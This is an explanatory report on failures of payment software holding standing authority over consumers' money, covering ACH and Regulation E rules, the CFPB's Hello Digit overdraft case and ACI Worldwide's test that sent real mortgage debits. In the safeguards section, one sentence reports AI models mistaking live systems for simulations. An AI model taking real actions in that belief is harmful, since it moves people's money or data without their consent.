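# Failure patterns in software with standing authority to move consumers' money

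## How software gets permission to move a person's money

Standing authority is permission that a person gives once for software to move their money without asking each time. People give it when they let an electric company collect its bill from a bank account every month, use a savings app that moves spare cash out of a checking account, or leave a card number with a streaming service. They also give it when they hire a robo-adviser, a firm whose software manages investments without asking clients to approve each trade. More recently, some people have given it to AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that take actions, such as purchases, to carry out a user's request.

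The arrangement usually works, and at a very large scale. Much of it in the United States runs over the Automated Clearing House (ACH) network, which links all US bank and credit union accounts. Nacha, which writes the network's rules, reports in its *ACH Payments Fact Sheet* that the network carried 35.2 billion payments worth $93 trillion in 2025. But standing authority fails differently from a single approval. A person approving one payment sees the payee, amount and date before the money moves, while a person who gave standing authority agreed to a rule, perhaps months earlier, and usually sees what the software did only afterwards, in the account. A mistake in the rule, or in the data behind it, can repeat or reach many customers before anyone looks.

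US payment rules draw the line between the two in their own terms, which do not quite match. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumer accounts, has a category of "preauthorized" transfers. The Federal Reserve's *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation E* defines these as transfers that the consumer authorizes in advance, that recur at substantially regular intervals and that need no further action from the consumer. According to America's Credit Unions' *Preauthorized Transfers*, a payment is not preauthorized if the customer has to enter instructions each month to start it. Nacha uses the term "Standing Authorization" for something narrower than standing authority. In its *Meaningful Modernization* rule changes, the term means an advance permission under which the consumer still starts each debit, for instance by speaking to a virtual assistant.

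An app that withdraws money whenever its software calculates that the customer can spare it fits neither definition neatly. The customer does nothing to start each withdrawal, but the withdrawals happen at irregular intervals. The classification matters because several of Regulation E's protections apply only to preauthorized transfers.

### The main forms of standing authority

The main method is the recurring ACH debit, an instruction sent in batches through the ACH network to pull money out of a bank account. The company that is owed the money starts the debit, and the customer's bank responds to it. The authorization the customer signed limits the debit's amounts and dates, but the company keeps that document and the customer's bank does not ordinarily see it. A customer can end the arrangement by revoking the permission with the company or by ordering the bank to stop payment. ACH debits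 are comparatively easy to undo because the customer's bank can return an unauthorized one for about two months.

A stored card works through the card networks instead. Visa's *Credentialed Transactions Developer Guide* separates customer-initiated payments from merchant-initiated ones, which the merchant processes without the customer's active involvement. Scheduled and ongoing charges are merchant-initiated, but Visa requires each series to begin with a payment the customer makes, when the customer also agrees to let the merchant keep the card details. According to Braintree's *Visa Stored Credential Framework*, a payment processor's guide for merchants, the agreement must state the amount or how the merchant will calculate it, the frequency or the event that will prompt a charge, and the cancellation policy. A customer can therefore agree to a calculation method without seeing an amount.

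Replacing a stored card does not reliably end the charges, because Visa runs a service that gives merchants updated card details. The customer has to cancel with the merchant or get the bank to block the payment. If a bank cannot block a recurring debit-card payment, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation E, lets it use a third party, as long as the customer's account is not debited. Cardholders can also dispute charges afterward, under Regulation E for debit cards and the Truth in Lending Act for credit cards.

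The law on cancelling with the merchant is unsettled. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule, which required that ending a subscription be no harder than starting one. A federal appeals court struck it down because the agency had skipped a required economic analysis (Jones Day, *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule*, 2026). The FTC has since reopened the rulemaking, with comments due in April 2026. Gibson Dunn expects the agency to keep bringing cases in the meantime under older statutes, chiefly a 2010 law on online subscriptions (*FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur*).

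Discretionary authority over investments predates this software. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) lists asset managers who trade for clients among the forms of delegation that financial markets have long relied on. The client signs an agreement that lets the adviser choose and place trades, and a robo-adviser hands most of that work to a program. The limits come from the agreement, the client's stated goals and risk tolerance, and the adviser's legal duty to act in the client's best interest. The permission normally covers trading inside the account and deducting the firm's fee, but not sending the client's cash to strangers. A client can end it by giving notice, but trades already made stand. Clients cannot send back a trade as they can a debit, and Regulation E excludes transfers whose main purpose is to buy or sell securities through a regulated broker. Clients who lose money through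 the firm's fault must seek compensation from the firm, unless a regulator seeks it for them.

Sharing a bank username and password gives an app the broadest permission, because the app can then do whatever the customer can do online, limited only by its own promise. The customer revokes this permission by changing the password. With an access token, which is a more careful method, the customer logs in on the bank's own page and the bank issues the app a separate credential. The bank can limit this credential to certain accounts or to reading balances, and can cancel it without affecting the password. Many apps use a login or token only to view the account, then pull the money by ACH debit. The customer has then given two permissions, and cancelling one does not necessarily cancel the other. The federal rule meant to govern this kind of access is under reconsideration, which leaves banks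 and apps with "continued uncertainty" (Venable, *CFPB Agenda Shows Where Existing Rules May Change*, 2026).

Whether a customer can recover money moved with a shared login depends on whether Regulation E counts the transfer as unauthorized. An unauthorized transfer is one that someone without actual authority starts and from which the consumer gets no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access, even if that person goes beyond what the consumer allowed, until the consumer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. The exclusion does not apply when a fraudster tricked the consumer into sharing the login, according to the CFPB answers reproduced in MCUN's *Regulation E Session 2* (2025). A customer whose chosen app took too much may therefore lack the clear claim against the bank that a fraud victim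 has. The same problem arises with AI agents.

Two newer forms of permission are the token allowance and the payment mandate. A token allowance is recorded on a blockchain and lets a program withdraw a user's tokens up to a set amount. A payment mandate is a record, often digitally signed, of what a user has allowed an agent to pay for.

### One ACH debit, from the company's file to the customer's account

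Suppose an electric company is due to collect $120 from a customer on Wednesday, June 3, 2026, under a permission the customer gave a year earlier. On Tuesday the company's software writes an entry with the customer's account number, the number that identifies the customer's bank, and the amount. It sends the entry to the company's bank in a file with other customers' entries. Some companies hire a payment processor to prepare and send these files. The company's bank most likely merges the file with others and passes it to one of two ACH operators, the Federal Reserve or The Clearing House. Nacha's *How ACH Payments Work* describes this step, also using an electric bill as its example. The operator sorts the entries and sends each one to the bank that holds the customer's account. On settlement day the customer's bank debits the account. *Automated Clearing House*, a guide for examiners at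 the NCUA, which regulates credit unions, gives the same sequence.

Under Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedACH Processing Schedule*, if the Federal Reserve has the file by 8 p.m. Eastern time on Tuesday, it aims to deliver the entries by 10 p.m., and the banks settle with each other at 8:30 on Wednesday morning. For faster settlement, a company can use one of three same-day windows. A file that arrives by 10:30 a.m., for example, settles at 1 p.m. Nothing settles on weekends or federal holidays. A company cannot load a year of debits into the network in advance, because Nacha does not allow a debit to carry a settlement date more than one banking day ahead. The company's own software therefore has to keep the schedule and release each debit at the right time.

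No step in this sequence requires anyone to compare the entry with what the customer signed. The customer's bank can request proof of authorization only through the company's bank, which has ten banking days to provide it or agree to take the debit back. Because Nacha made one label in the file optional, the customer's bank may be unable to tell a one-time debit from a recurring one. EPCOR's *2026 ACH Rules Update for Corporate Originators and Third-Party Senders* describes new rules that require companies that send ACH payments to monitor them for fraud, starting in March 2026 for the largest companies and June for the rest. Fraud is a different problem from a company sending a mistaken file in good faith.

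So the main safeguard comes after the money has moved. If the account is closed or holds less than $120, the customer's bank must return the debit in time for the company's bank to have it by the opening of business on the second banking day after settlement, here Friday, June 5. A customer who did not authorize the debit has longer. Under the return rules in Nacha's *Proposed Modifications to the Rules* (2026), which keep the existing deadline, the customer gives the bank a signed statement and the bank promptly refunds the money. The return must reach the company's bank by the opening of the banking day after the sixtieth calendar day from settlement, here Monday, August 3.

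When a bank returns a debit, it attaches a code that gives the reason. Until 2020, banks used one code, R10, both for debits the customer had never authorized and for debits on the wrong date or in the wrong amount. Nacha's *Repurposed R11 Code Gets Put to Good Use in its First Year* (2021) describes the change that gave the second kind its own code, R11. This separation is useful for studying software with standing authority, because the customer has often given permission and the problem is how the software used it.

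The company can also correct its own mistake by sending a reversing entry, which can settle the same day, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Same Day ACH Frequently Asked Questions*. Nacha's *Request for Comment/Request for Information* (2026) proposes to speed up returns that need no human judgment, such as those for closed accounts and stopped payments, by making their deadline nine and a half hours earlier from September 2028. These make up about 35 percent of all returns. One argument for the change is that a company that learns of a return sooner can hold back further debits of the same kind.

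### What Regulation E requires

Congress passed the Electronic Fund Transfer Act in 1978, and Regulation E implements it. The regulation's central rule for recurring transfers, set out in the eCFR's *Preauthorized transfers*, is that a company may take them from a consumer's account only with a written authorization that the consumer has signed or "similarly authenticated". The company must give the consumer a copy. If a transfer will differ in amount from the last one, or from the amount agreed, the company or the bank must send written notice at least 10 days ahead. The consumer may choose to be notified only about transfers outside an agreed range, but the notice gives almost no protection if that range is wide enough.

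The customer can stop a preauthorized transfer by telling the bank at least three business days before it is due. A phone call is enough, but the bank may ask for written confirmation, and the stop order lapses after 14 days if the customer does not send that confirmation. If software decides on Monday to debit an account on Tuesday, the customer cannot give the required notice.

The rules on errors cover electronic transfers generally, not just preauthorized ones. An "error" includes an unauthorized or incorrect transfer. The deadlines below come from *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* (Benton, 2025), an article by a Federal Reserve specialist.

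| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Customer reports the error | 60 days after the bank sends the statement that first shows it |
| Bank finishes its investigation | 10 business days after the report (20 if the account is new) |
| Bank takes longer, after provisionally crediting the customer | 45 calendar days after the report |
| The same, for debit-card purchases, transfers started abroad and new accounts | 90 calendar days after the report |
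| Bank corrects a confirmed error | 1 business day after finding it |
| Bank tells the customer the result | 3 business days after finishing |

When a customer says that a transfer was unauthorized, the bank has to prove that it was authorized, and it may not make the customer go to the merchant or the police first. This protection is strong, but it depends on the customer reading the statement. Benton notes that the procedures begin when a customer gives notice and do not apply when the bank discovers and corrects an error by itself.

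Delay can also cost the customer money, and *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) explains how much. A customer whose card is lost or stolen may owe up to $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of learning of the loss, and up to $500 if they tell it later. An unauthorized ACH debit normally involves no card or code. In that case, the customer owes nothing for transfers made up to the sixtieth day after the bank sends the statement, but may owe the full amount of later transfers if the bank shows that an earlier report would have prevented them. In Benton's example, a stranger takes $200 in March, the bank sends the statement on April 2, and the stranger takes another $400 on June 2. The customer reports both transfers on June 3, and can lose the $400 but not the $200.

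Nacha and Regulation E thus each set a 60-day period, but Nacha's starts at settlement and Regulation E's starts with the statement. If the electric company's customer gets a statement on June 30, a report on August 20 is still in time under Regulation E, even though the ordinary period for returning the debit through the network ended on August 3. The bank must still investigate, but it may have to recover the money some other way.

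### Unfair and deceptive practices, and what a consent order establishes

Regulation E governs transfers and has little bearing on a company's promise that its software will never cause an overdraft, or on careless testing of its systems. US regulators mostly rely on broader prohibitions for such conduct. The Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010, which the CFPB enforces, bans "unfair, deceptive, or abusive" practices, and Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair and deceptive ones.

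A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2023) with the payment processor ACI Worldwide quotes this test and applies it to debits that customers had never approved. The requirement that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury suits standing authority particularly well. The CFPB reasoned that some of those customers discovered the debits too late to limit the harm.

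Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, whose approach the CFPB also follows, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choices. The regulator need not show that the company meant to mislead anyone, so a claim about software can be deceptive even if the company's engineers believed it. A company can also treat its customers unfairly without telling them anything false.

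Many of these cases end in a consent order, a settlement in which the regulator publishes its findings and the company accepts binding obligations. These may include redress, which is money returned to harmed customers, and a penalty paid to the government. ACI agreed to its order using the standard wording, "without admitting or denying" the findings of fact or conclusions of law, except those that gave the CFPB jurisdiction. No court has tested the findings, and a customer who sues over the same events generally has to prove them.

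Consent orders are often the most detailed public account of how a payment system failed, because a regulator can demand internal records that no customer or journalist will see. They are also negotiated, so a company may settle a claim it thinks it could have beaten just to end the case, and a regulator may drop a claim it could have proved. The dates and transaction counts are probably the most reliable part, since both sides had the records. A finding that a failure was "unfair" is the regulator's legal conclusion, which the company has only agreed not to contest.

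## Hello Digit: a savings app that guaranteed no overdrafts

Hello Digit, usually called Digit, ran an app that moved small sums from customers' checking accounts into savings. The company began in 2013 and had 600,000 paying members in December 2021, when the lender Oportun bought it for about $211 million. Eight months later the CFPB issued a consent order against Digit. The company had promised that its transfers would not overdraw customers' accounts, although it knew some did.

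Digit's trouble came from what it promised about its software's errors and how it treated the customers who suffered them. The software seems to have worked much as the company expected, with a low error rate, and the case involves no hacker or sudden breakdown.

### How the app chose its transfers

A new customer gave Digit two permissions. The first let Digit read the account's balance and transactions, using the customer's online-banking login through Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts. The second let Digit withdraw money by ACH debit. Saving began automatically once the software had analyzed the account, according to Comparably's *Digit FAQs*, a copy of the app's help pages.

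Each business day, the software estimated how much the customer could spare, using the checking balance, expected income, upcoming bills, recent spending and any limits the customer had set. The formula was proprietary, but roughly, it added income due soon to the balance, subtracted the bills and everyday spending likely to come first, and saved part of what remained. The software inferred bills from past payments, and customers could not enter one by hand. It could easily learn a monthly rent payment but was much less likely to anticipate a car repair.

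GOBankingRates' *Digit Review* describes withdrawals of $5 to $50 every two to three days. Digit held the money in an account in its own name for its customers' benefit, and customers could withdraw it at any time. They could also pause saving, cap the daily amount for a particular goal, or set a "Safe Saving Level", a checking balance below which the app would not save. Customers who joined after July 2019 paid $5 a month.

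### How an out-of-date balance causes an overdraft

Digit chose each debit using a past balance, not a live one. Its help pages explain that the balance updated twice a day or only every two to three days, depending on the customer's bank. The debit then reached the checking account one business day after the software created it, and the customer could not cancel a confirmed transfer.

An invented example shows how the delays combine. A customer with a Safe Saving Level of $100 expects a paycheck on Friday, March 12, 2021. The app last read the balance as $160 and predicts $40 of spending before Friday, so it calculates that it can take $20 and leave $100.

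| Time | Event | Real balance | Balance in the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, March 8, morning | The app receives a new reading | $160 | $160 |
| Monday evening | The customer pays $110 for a car repair | $50 | $160 |
| Tuesday evening | The customer spends $40 on groceries | $10 | $160 |
| Wednesday morning | The software creates a $20 debit | $10 | $160 |
| Thursday morning | The debit reaches the account | −$10 | $160 |
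| Thursday evening | The bank charges a $35 overdraft fee, and the app receives a new reading | −$45 | −$45 |

A bank charges an overdraft fee when it pays an item that takes an account below zero. Here the customer pays $35 because the app saved $20. If the app had read the current balance of $10, it would have saved nothing. The $100 floor did not help because the software could only compare it with the old balance. The customer also could not quickly take the $20 back, because Digit did not release a transfer until it had cleared.

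Digit partly acknowledged the problem in its help pages. It recommended a minimum balance of at least $100 because balances arrived at different times, and told customers whose reported balance never changed to pause saving manually. Software can make that check automatically, for instance by refusing to debit any account whose last balance reading is more than a day old. People whose banks report slowly would then save less.

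Even an up-to-date balance would leave some risk. If the customer really had $160 on Wednesday morning and spent $150 that evening, Thursday's $20 debit would still overdraw the account. An app that relies on next-day debits cannot rule out overdrafts, because it does not know what the customer will spend overnight. It can promise to pay the resulting fees, as Digit did, but Digit also promised that there would be no overdrafts.

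The customer depended mainly on Digit's promise to cover the loss because Regulation E offers little help. The customer had authorized Digit's debits, and the software withdrew the amount it had calculated, so the transfer was neither unauthorized nor obviously incorrect. The customer also had too little time to stop the payment through the bank.

### What the CFPB found

The order of August 10, 2022 concerned three sets of statements. Digit had told customers that its tool "never transfers more than you can afford" and had given a "no overdraft guarantee". The CFPB found that the tool routinely caused overdraft fees and that the company received complaints about them every day. Digit had also said it would reimburse customers if they were overdrawn. It had received nearly 70,000 reimbursement requests since 2017 and had often refused them.

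The third finding was that Digit had kept a significant amount of the interest earned on customers' money, from as early as mid-2017, although it had told them it would not keep any. The algorithm was not involved, but the problem came from the same arrangement, in which a company moves customers' cash and also chooses where to keep it. Robo-advisers have faced a similar conflict of interest over clients' cash.

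The CFPB's most damaging finding, reported in Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB enters into consent order with fintech company* (2022), was that Digit had known "from its inception" that its algorithms could not precisely predict a suitable amount to withdraw, and that its transfers routinely caused overdrafts. Its marketing nevertheless said that the tool saved "the perfect amount". According to Goodman and Tilley's *CFPB Announces $2.7 Million Fine Against Consumer Budget-Management Fintech Company* (2022), the CFPB also alleged that the company knew its software sometimes relied on stale or inaccurate information, and that 1–2 percent of its users incurred overdrafts because of the service.

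Digit neither admitted nor denied any of this. But customers were complaining daily, and its own help pages described the slow balance updates. Digit very likely knew about the problem by 2017, even if it didn't at the start.

All three violations were deceptive practices under the Consumer Financial Protection Act. The CFPB's director, Rohit Chopra, presented the case as being about "faulty algorithms", and Consumer Finance Monitor thought the agency was trying to make algorithms look bad. The legal findings concern a narrower issue, the difference between what Digit told customers and what happened. They set no standard for how accurate a savings algorithm must be or how recent its data must be. If Digit had advertised a small risk of overdrafts and paid every claim, the CFPB would have needed a different legal theory, probably that the transfers themselves were unfair.

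### The guarantee and its refund terms

Digit's help pages promised refunds with no conditions attached: "The fee is on us if Digit saves too much." Reviewers described a more limited promise. GOBankingRates wrote that Digit would reimburse overdraft charges "up to two instances", while Money Done Right's *Digit Review 2023* (2023) put the limit at two incidents per year. A customer of several years could claim two refunds in total under the first version, but two every year under the second. Since the two reviewers disagreed about the app's main safeguard, ordinary customers probably did not know its terms either.

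A cap of either kind is a poor fit for this sort of error because some customers are overdrawn far more often than others. A $20 debit will hardly ever overdraw people who keep $2,000 in checking, but people who regularly run down to their last $50 before payday may be overdrawn again and again, so they are the most likely to reach the limit. According to Chopra, these are also the people Digit aimed at, "consumers having trouble saving on their own". The cap may explain some of the refusals, though the CFPB's public summaries do not give the reasons for them.

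Requiring customers to request refunds also reduced the number who received them. A customer had to notice the fee, connect it with a small transfer the day before, remember the guarantee and write to the company. Digit's software was already reading the account's transactions, where a bank's overdraft fee normally appears as a separate line. The company could probably have found many of these fees and refunded them without a request, at least where its own debit had clearly overdrawn the account.

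Other apps put similar conditions on refunds. The *External overdraft reimbursement policy* of Albert, a competing financial app, requires a screenshot or statement, submitted within 90 days of the charge, that shows both the fee and the transfer that caused it. Albert does not send reimbursements to closed accounts, so a customer who quits after an overdraft may lose the refund.

### Why a rare error became routine

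Oportun responded to the order with a statement, reported by Banking Dive, that the investigation had found a success rate better than 99.99 percent, with a transfer causing an overdraft fee "less than 0.008% of the time", or fewer than one transfer in 12,500. The CFPB alleged that 1–2 percent of users incurred overdrafts. Both figures can be true because Oportun's is a share of transfers and the CFPB's is a share of users.

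Suppose, as an illustration, that each customer has 130 transfers a year, or two and a half a week, and that 1.5 percent of customers have at least one overdraft in that time. If every transfer has the same chance p of causing an overdraft, independent of the others, a customer's chance of getting through the year without one is (1 − p)^130. Setting that equal to 98.5 percent gives a p of about 0.0116 percent, or one transfer in 8,600. An engineer looking at the transfer log would see that 99.988 percent of transfers caused no overdraft.

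At Oportun's ceiling of 0.008 percent, 130 transfers a year would lead to an overdraft fee for about 1 percent of customers, which is the bottom of the CFPB's range. Digit's 600,000 members would make 78 million transfers a year and incur about 6,200 fees, or 17 a day. At the 1.5 percent rate, about 9,000 people would be charged a fee each year, or 25 a day, so one should expect daily complaints at either rate.

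The number of refund requests is higher than either estimate. Customers made nearly 70,000 requests between 2017 and August 2022, or more than 30 a day, and Digit may have had fewer members in the earlier years. Some customers may have claimed for overdrafts that Digit had not caused, and the app may have made more than 130 transfers per customer. Oportun's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025, reports 1.1 billion algorithmic transfers over a little more than ten years, which suggests a busier system than the one in the illustration. At a rate of 0.008 percent, those transfers would have led to 88,000 overdraft fees, although the rate may well have changed over the period.

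Assuming independence also makes the app look safer than it is. If the same people overdraw repeatedly, a given number of fees falls on fewer customers, and each of them loses more. An average across all users then understates the risk to someone with a low balance and overstates it for everyone else.

The risk also depends on how often the app moves money. At the same error rate per transfer, an app that moved money once a week would expose about 0.4 percent of customers to an overdraft in a year, compared with 1 percent at 130 transfers. Weekly transfers would probably be larger and therefore riskier, so the real gain would be smaller. The promise of "no overdrafts" covers the whole time a customer uses the app, so a success rate per transfer does not show whether the company is keeping it.

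### The penalty and the redress

Digit had to pay a $2.7 million penalty and, according to the CFPB's *Hello Digit, LLC*, at least $68,145 in redress to customers whose reimbursement requests it had denied. The penalty, about 40 times the minimum redress, went to the CFPB's victims relief fund rather than directly to Digit's customers.

Oportun said the smaller number represented 1,947 customers at about $35 each. Multiplying 1,947 by $35 gives exactly $68,145, which suggests that the parties used one standard fee per customer rather than adding up what each bank had charged.

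Taken alone, the redress makes the harm look trivial, and it supports part of the company's case. If the 1,947 customers cover every valid claim that Digit refused, they amount to fewer than 3 percent of the nearly 70,000 requests. Digit must then have paid most requests or had good grounds to refuse them. That is hard to reconcile with the CFPB's statement that the company "often" denied customers, unless many of the refusals were justified or the minimum left some people out.

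But the $68,145 in redress for denied requests covers only the fees that customers asked Digit to repay and that Digit wrongly kept refusing. It leaves out the interest that Digit kept and the fees of people who never noticed them or never asked for a refund. It also leaves out fees that Digit did refund, which still took $35 from a low account for days or weeks, and any further costs, such as another payment that failed because the first fee had used up the balance. If each of the 70,000 requests had been for a single $35 fee, the total would have been about $2.45 million, close to the size of the penalty. That total illustrates how much customers might have requested and is not an estimate of their final losses.

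For the people affected, $35 was large relative to what the app offered. It equals seven months of the $5 subscription, and a customer would have needed to keep $3,500 in the app for a full year to earn that much from Digit's 1 percent annual savings bonus.

The order lasts five years and bars the company from misrepresenting its automatic savings tool. According to Goodman and Tilley, it also required the company to submit a comprehensive compliance plan for the CFPB's approval.

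### The company's position and the later product

Oportun inherited the case. The CFPB had sent Digit a formal demand for information in 2020, more than a year before the purchase. Hill (2022) reported in *Oportun Earmarks Nearly $3M For CFPB Settlement Over Digit* that Oportun set money aside for the settlement the day before the CFPB announced it. The company said it disagreed with the CFPB but was "happy to have it settled".

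Besides the low error rate, Digit's supporters could point to an optional feature that moved savings back into checking when the balance fell below a chosen level. Digit said on its help pages that the feature prevented an average of two overdraft fees a year. If that is right, the app prevented far more overdrafts among the feature's users than it caused. But the figure is the company's own, and some of those accounts may have run low only because the app had taken money out of them. The feature also depended on the same delayed balances. And preventing fees for some customers did not compensate others who paid fees because of the app.

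Digit's savings service still operates, now under the name Set & Save. The app itself took the Oportun name after the acquisition, as The Penny Hoarder's *Oportun App Review 2024* (2024) notes. Oportun's annual report says the service has set aside more than $12.5 billion since 2015, averaging over $1,800 per member per year. The report still describes software that learns how much a member can save each day without affecting bills or daily spending. Oportun's *The savings app built around you* lists a monthly price of $5.99.

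The customer contract is much more cautious than Digit's old advertising. Oportun's *Terms of Use* (2022), dated December, four months after the order, warned that the company's "robots" could not anticipate everything and that "ultimately you, not us, are responsible" for keeping enough money in the account. Oportun's *Terms and conditions* (2025) keep that clause and explain how overdrafts happen. A transfer may take up to five business days to post, and the account can end up negative if the customer spends money in the meantime. The terms recommend the Safe Saving Level to reduce the risk. They also withdraw the promise behind the old complaint about interest, stating that Oportun may earn interest on members' money and that members will receive none.

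The permission remains broad. Oportun can make automatic transfers several times a day, up to $2,000 a week, without notifying customers before each one. Its forecasts may have improved since 2022, but the terms show that there is still a delay between choosing a transfer and taking the money. Oportun can reimburse a fee but does not have to, and disputes go to binding arbitration with no class actions. Under these terms, a customer whom the app overdraws gets a more honest warning than Digit's customers did but has a weaker claim to the $35.

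## ACI Worldwide: a software test that sent out $2.3 billion in mortgage debits

In April 2021, hundreds of thousands of mortgage borrowers faced withdrawals that nobody had chosen, because a speed test at ACI Worldwide produced real payment instructions. Digit's customers, by contrast, had agreed to let an app choose its withdrawals.

One of the largest clients of the payment processor ACI Worldwide was Nationstar Mortgage, which trades as Mr. Cooper and collects payments on more than four million home loans. Borrowers could use ACI's bill-payment platform, Speedpay, to schedule one-time or recurring mortgage payments. The mistaken debit entries totaled $2.389 billion, which regulators usually round down to $2.3 billion.

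### From the test to the borrowers' accounts

ACI wanted Speedpay to generate Mr. Cooper's ACH files faster, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance/Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2023), a settlement between ACI and state attorneys general. On Friday, April 23, contractors ran a performance test that simulated processing a large number of payments. ACI's policy was to use dummy records in such tests, or to strip customers' details from real ones. The contractors got around the policy and used unaltered data from Mr. Cooper borrowers' earlier transactions. The CFPB found in its 2023 consent order that no one checked the data before the tests ran.

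The test therefore produced files that banks could act on. Speedpay treated them as genuine and sent them to ACI's bank. The bank, unaware that they came from a test, passed them into the ACH network, where no step requires anyone to check a debit against the customer's permission.

The files held 1,431,377 debits and 1,444 credits for 478,568 accounts, or about three entries per account. The average entry was for $1,667, which works out to almost $5,000 per borrower. When it announced the order, the CFPB said that the debits had hit more than 60,000 accounts at one bank for over $330 million by Saturday morning, and that the available balance of about 7,300 of those customers had fallen by more than $10,000 overnight.

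The order does not explain why borrowers had several debits each. The contractors may have used several months of past payments, which would also fit the case of a Long Island woman interviewed for RiverheadLocal's *Local homeowners shocked by thousands in unauthorized mortgage payments withdrawn* (2021). Her account showed five mortgage payments, totaling more than $10,000, although she had never set up automatic payments and did not pay online. ACI's system needed only the account details to debit an account, not standing authority, and a company may keep those details after a single payment.

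Customers found the problem before ACI did. They woke on Saturday to overdraft notices, and those who called Mr. Cooper could not get an answer. The Long Island woman's bank branch told her it could not help until Monday because the charges were still pending. As complaints mounted, Mr. Cooper alerted ACI. The debits appeared to come from Mr. Cooper, and the CFPB at first blamed the mortgage company for them. Most borrowers had probably never heard of ACI, so they had to complain to companies that had not caused the error and could not explain it.

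Later on Saturday, ACI sent its bank reversing files, which contained credits to offset the mistaken debits and debits to offset the mistaken credits. The files entered the ACH network on Sunday. Both the original entries and the reversals settled on Monday, April 26.

### How the weekend limited the damage

ACH entries do not settle at weekends. Under the timetable in Nacha's *ACH Schedules and Funds Availability* (2021), Friday night's files could not settle until 8:30 on Monday morning, so ACI had the weekend to send corrections that would settle at the same time as the errors.

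Whether the corrections came in time for a customer depended on the customer's bank. Suppose a borrower had $4,000 in checking and the files contained three debits of $1,600. If the bank waited until Monday to process the debits, it took out $4,800 and put $4,800 back, and the borrower might never have noticed. If the bank processed them on arrival, the borrower's available balance was −$800 on Saturday morning. The bank could then refuse the borrower's other payments or charge a fee, even though it had not yet sent any money to ACI's bank.

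Banks can process ACH files when they receive them, which keeps balances current over a weekend, or wait until shortly before settlement, according to Corporate One (2022), a financial institution that serves credit unions. In April 2021, Mr. Cooper told customers in a statement quoted in Inman's *Servicer Mr. Cooper investigated for unauthorized withdrawals* (2021) that some banks had processed the payments on Saturday and others would on Monday, with a few payments or reversals not showing until Tuesday. The banks that updated balances soonest exposed their customers to the error, whereas up-to-date balances would have spared some of Digit's customers an overdraft.

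ACI told the attorneys general that it had offset about 99.998 percent of the mistaken debits before any money left customers' accounts, which leaves about 29 debits. Yet about 2,710 people told Mr. Cooper that the incident had harmed them financially. Both numbers can be right, because ACI's percentage measures only whether money left an account, and a customer can lose the use of money and be charged a fee as soon as the bank lowers the available balance. Mr. Cooper (2021) knew of only about 100 customers with possible fees on April 27, but that was just one day after settlement. The count of 2,710 is a better guide to the harm, though it omits anyone who did not report a loss.

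The correction gave some customers more than they had lost, perhaps because their banks had already canceled the debits when ACI's credits arrived. The excess came to about $2.9 million, and ACI gave up its right to recover it. ACI said it had corrected every wrongly debited account by the end of May.

A midweek test would probably have done more harm. Files sent on a Tuesday night could have settled at 8:30 on Wednesday morning, before enough customers had complained for Mr. Cooper to identify the cause. ACI could still have reversed many of the debits, because Nacha's *Reversals and Enforcement* gives companies five banking days after settlement to correct duplicates, wrong amounts and some other errors. But customers would have been without the money until the reversals went through. ACI did not arrange the delay that actually protected them, which came from the ACH settlement schedule.

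An instant-payment system has no such gap. Transfers on FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant-payment network, take seconds, and the network runs almost continuously, according to *Overview of FedNow*, a developer guide from the payment company Increase. Companies cannot pull money over FedNow, so a test there could not repeat ACI's exact mistake. The equivalent would be a test of software that has permission to push payments out of customers' accounts. If that software released real payments on a Friday night, the money would reach the recipients before customers woke up and could report the error.

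The sender could then ask for the money back, but could not reverse the payments. Visions Federal Credit Union's *What if I send an instant payment transaction to the incorrect account* tells customers that instant payments are "final and irrevocable" and that recovery is not guaranteed. How much this matters depends on who receives the money. Mr. Cooper would presumably return half a million mistaken mortgage payments, but if the payments went to half a million strangers, the sender would have to rely on each of them to return the money or go to court.

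The weekend gap may also narrow for older systems. The Federal Reserve (2025) plans to open two of its large-value settlement services on Sundays and weekday holidays, no earlier than 2028. The plan does not change ACH settlement, but if ACH did the same, a company would have less time to correct a Friday-night error.

### The four missing safeguards

The CFPB's order lists four things that ACI's security should have done, among others.

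| Missing safeguard | What it would have stopped |
|---|---|
| Keep the test system securely separate from the live one | Test files reaching ACI's bank, whatever data they contained |
| Detect and block test files with customers' financial data on their way to a contractor | Contractors obtaining real account numbers and payment amounts |
| Detect and block a contractor's use of that data to create ACH test files | The test producing files that could debit real accounts |
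| Detect and block those files before they entered the ACH network | The debits themselves, even after the other three safeguards had failed |

The first safeguard, standard in software development, is to run tests on a separate copy of the system that has no connection for sending real payments. A tester can then make a serious mistake without affecting customers. This matters most when the people or programs running a test are sure that nothing they do is real. AI models have also made that error, mistaking live systems for simulations.

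The second and third safeguards concern the data. If the test had used invented account numbers, the files might still have gone out, but banks would have returned most of the entries because the accounts did not exist. ACI had a policy on this, but its contractors could ignore it. State regulators found that ACI had not ensured that contractors sent requests for live databases to the correct group or confirmed that customers' details had been removed. The attorneys general's settlement now requires ACI to ensure that nobody can bypass its request system by email, phone or messaging, which suggests that the contractors may have obtained the data through an informal request.

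The fourth safeguard would have required the least knowledge of what had gone wrong. A borrower normally makes one mortgage payment a month, so software could have held any file with three debits for the same account on one day. Even a crude limit on each client's daily total would probably have caught the test files too. ACI processes more than 500 million bill payments a year for all its clients, or about 1.4 million a day on average, and the test files contained roughly that many for a single client.

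### Penalties, repayment and ACI's defense

The CFPB found that ACI had violated Regulation E by debiting accounts without valid written authorization. It also found that ACI had engaged in unfair practices by processing the mistaken entries and failing to protect customers' financial data. The legal case was much simpler than Digit's because no borrower had approved any of these entries.

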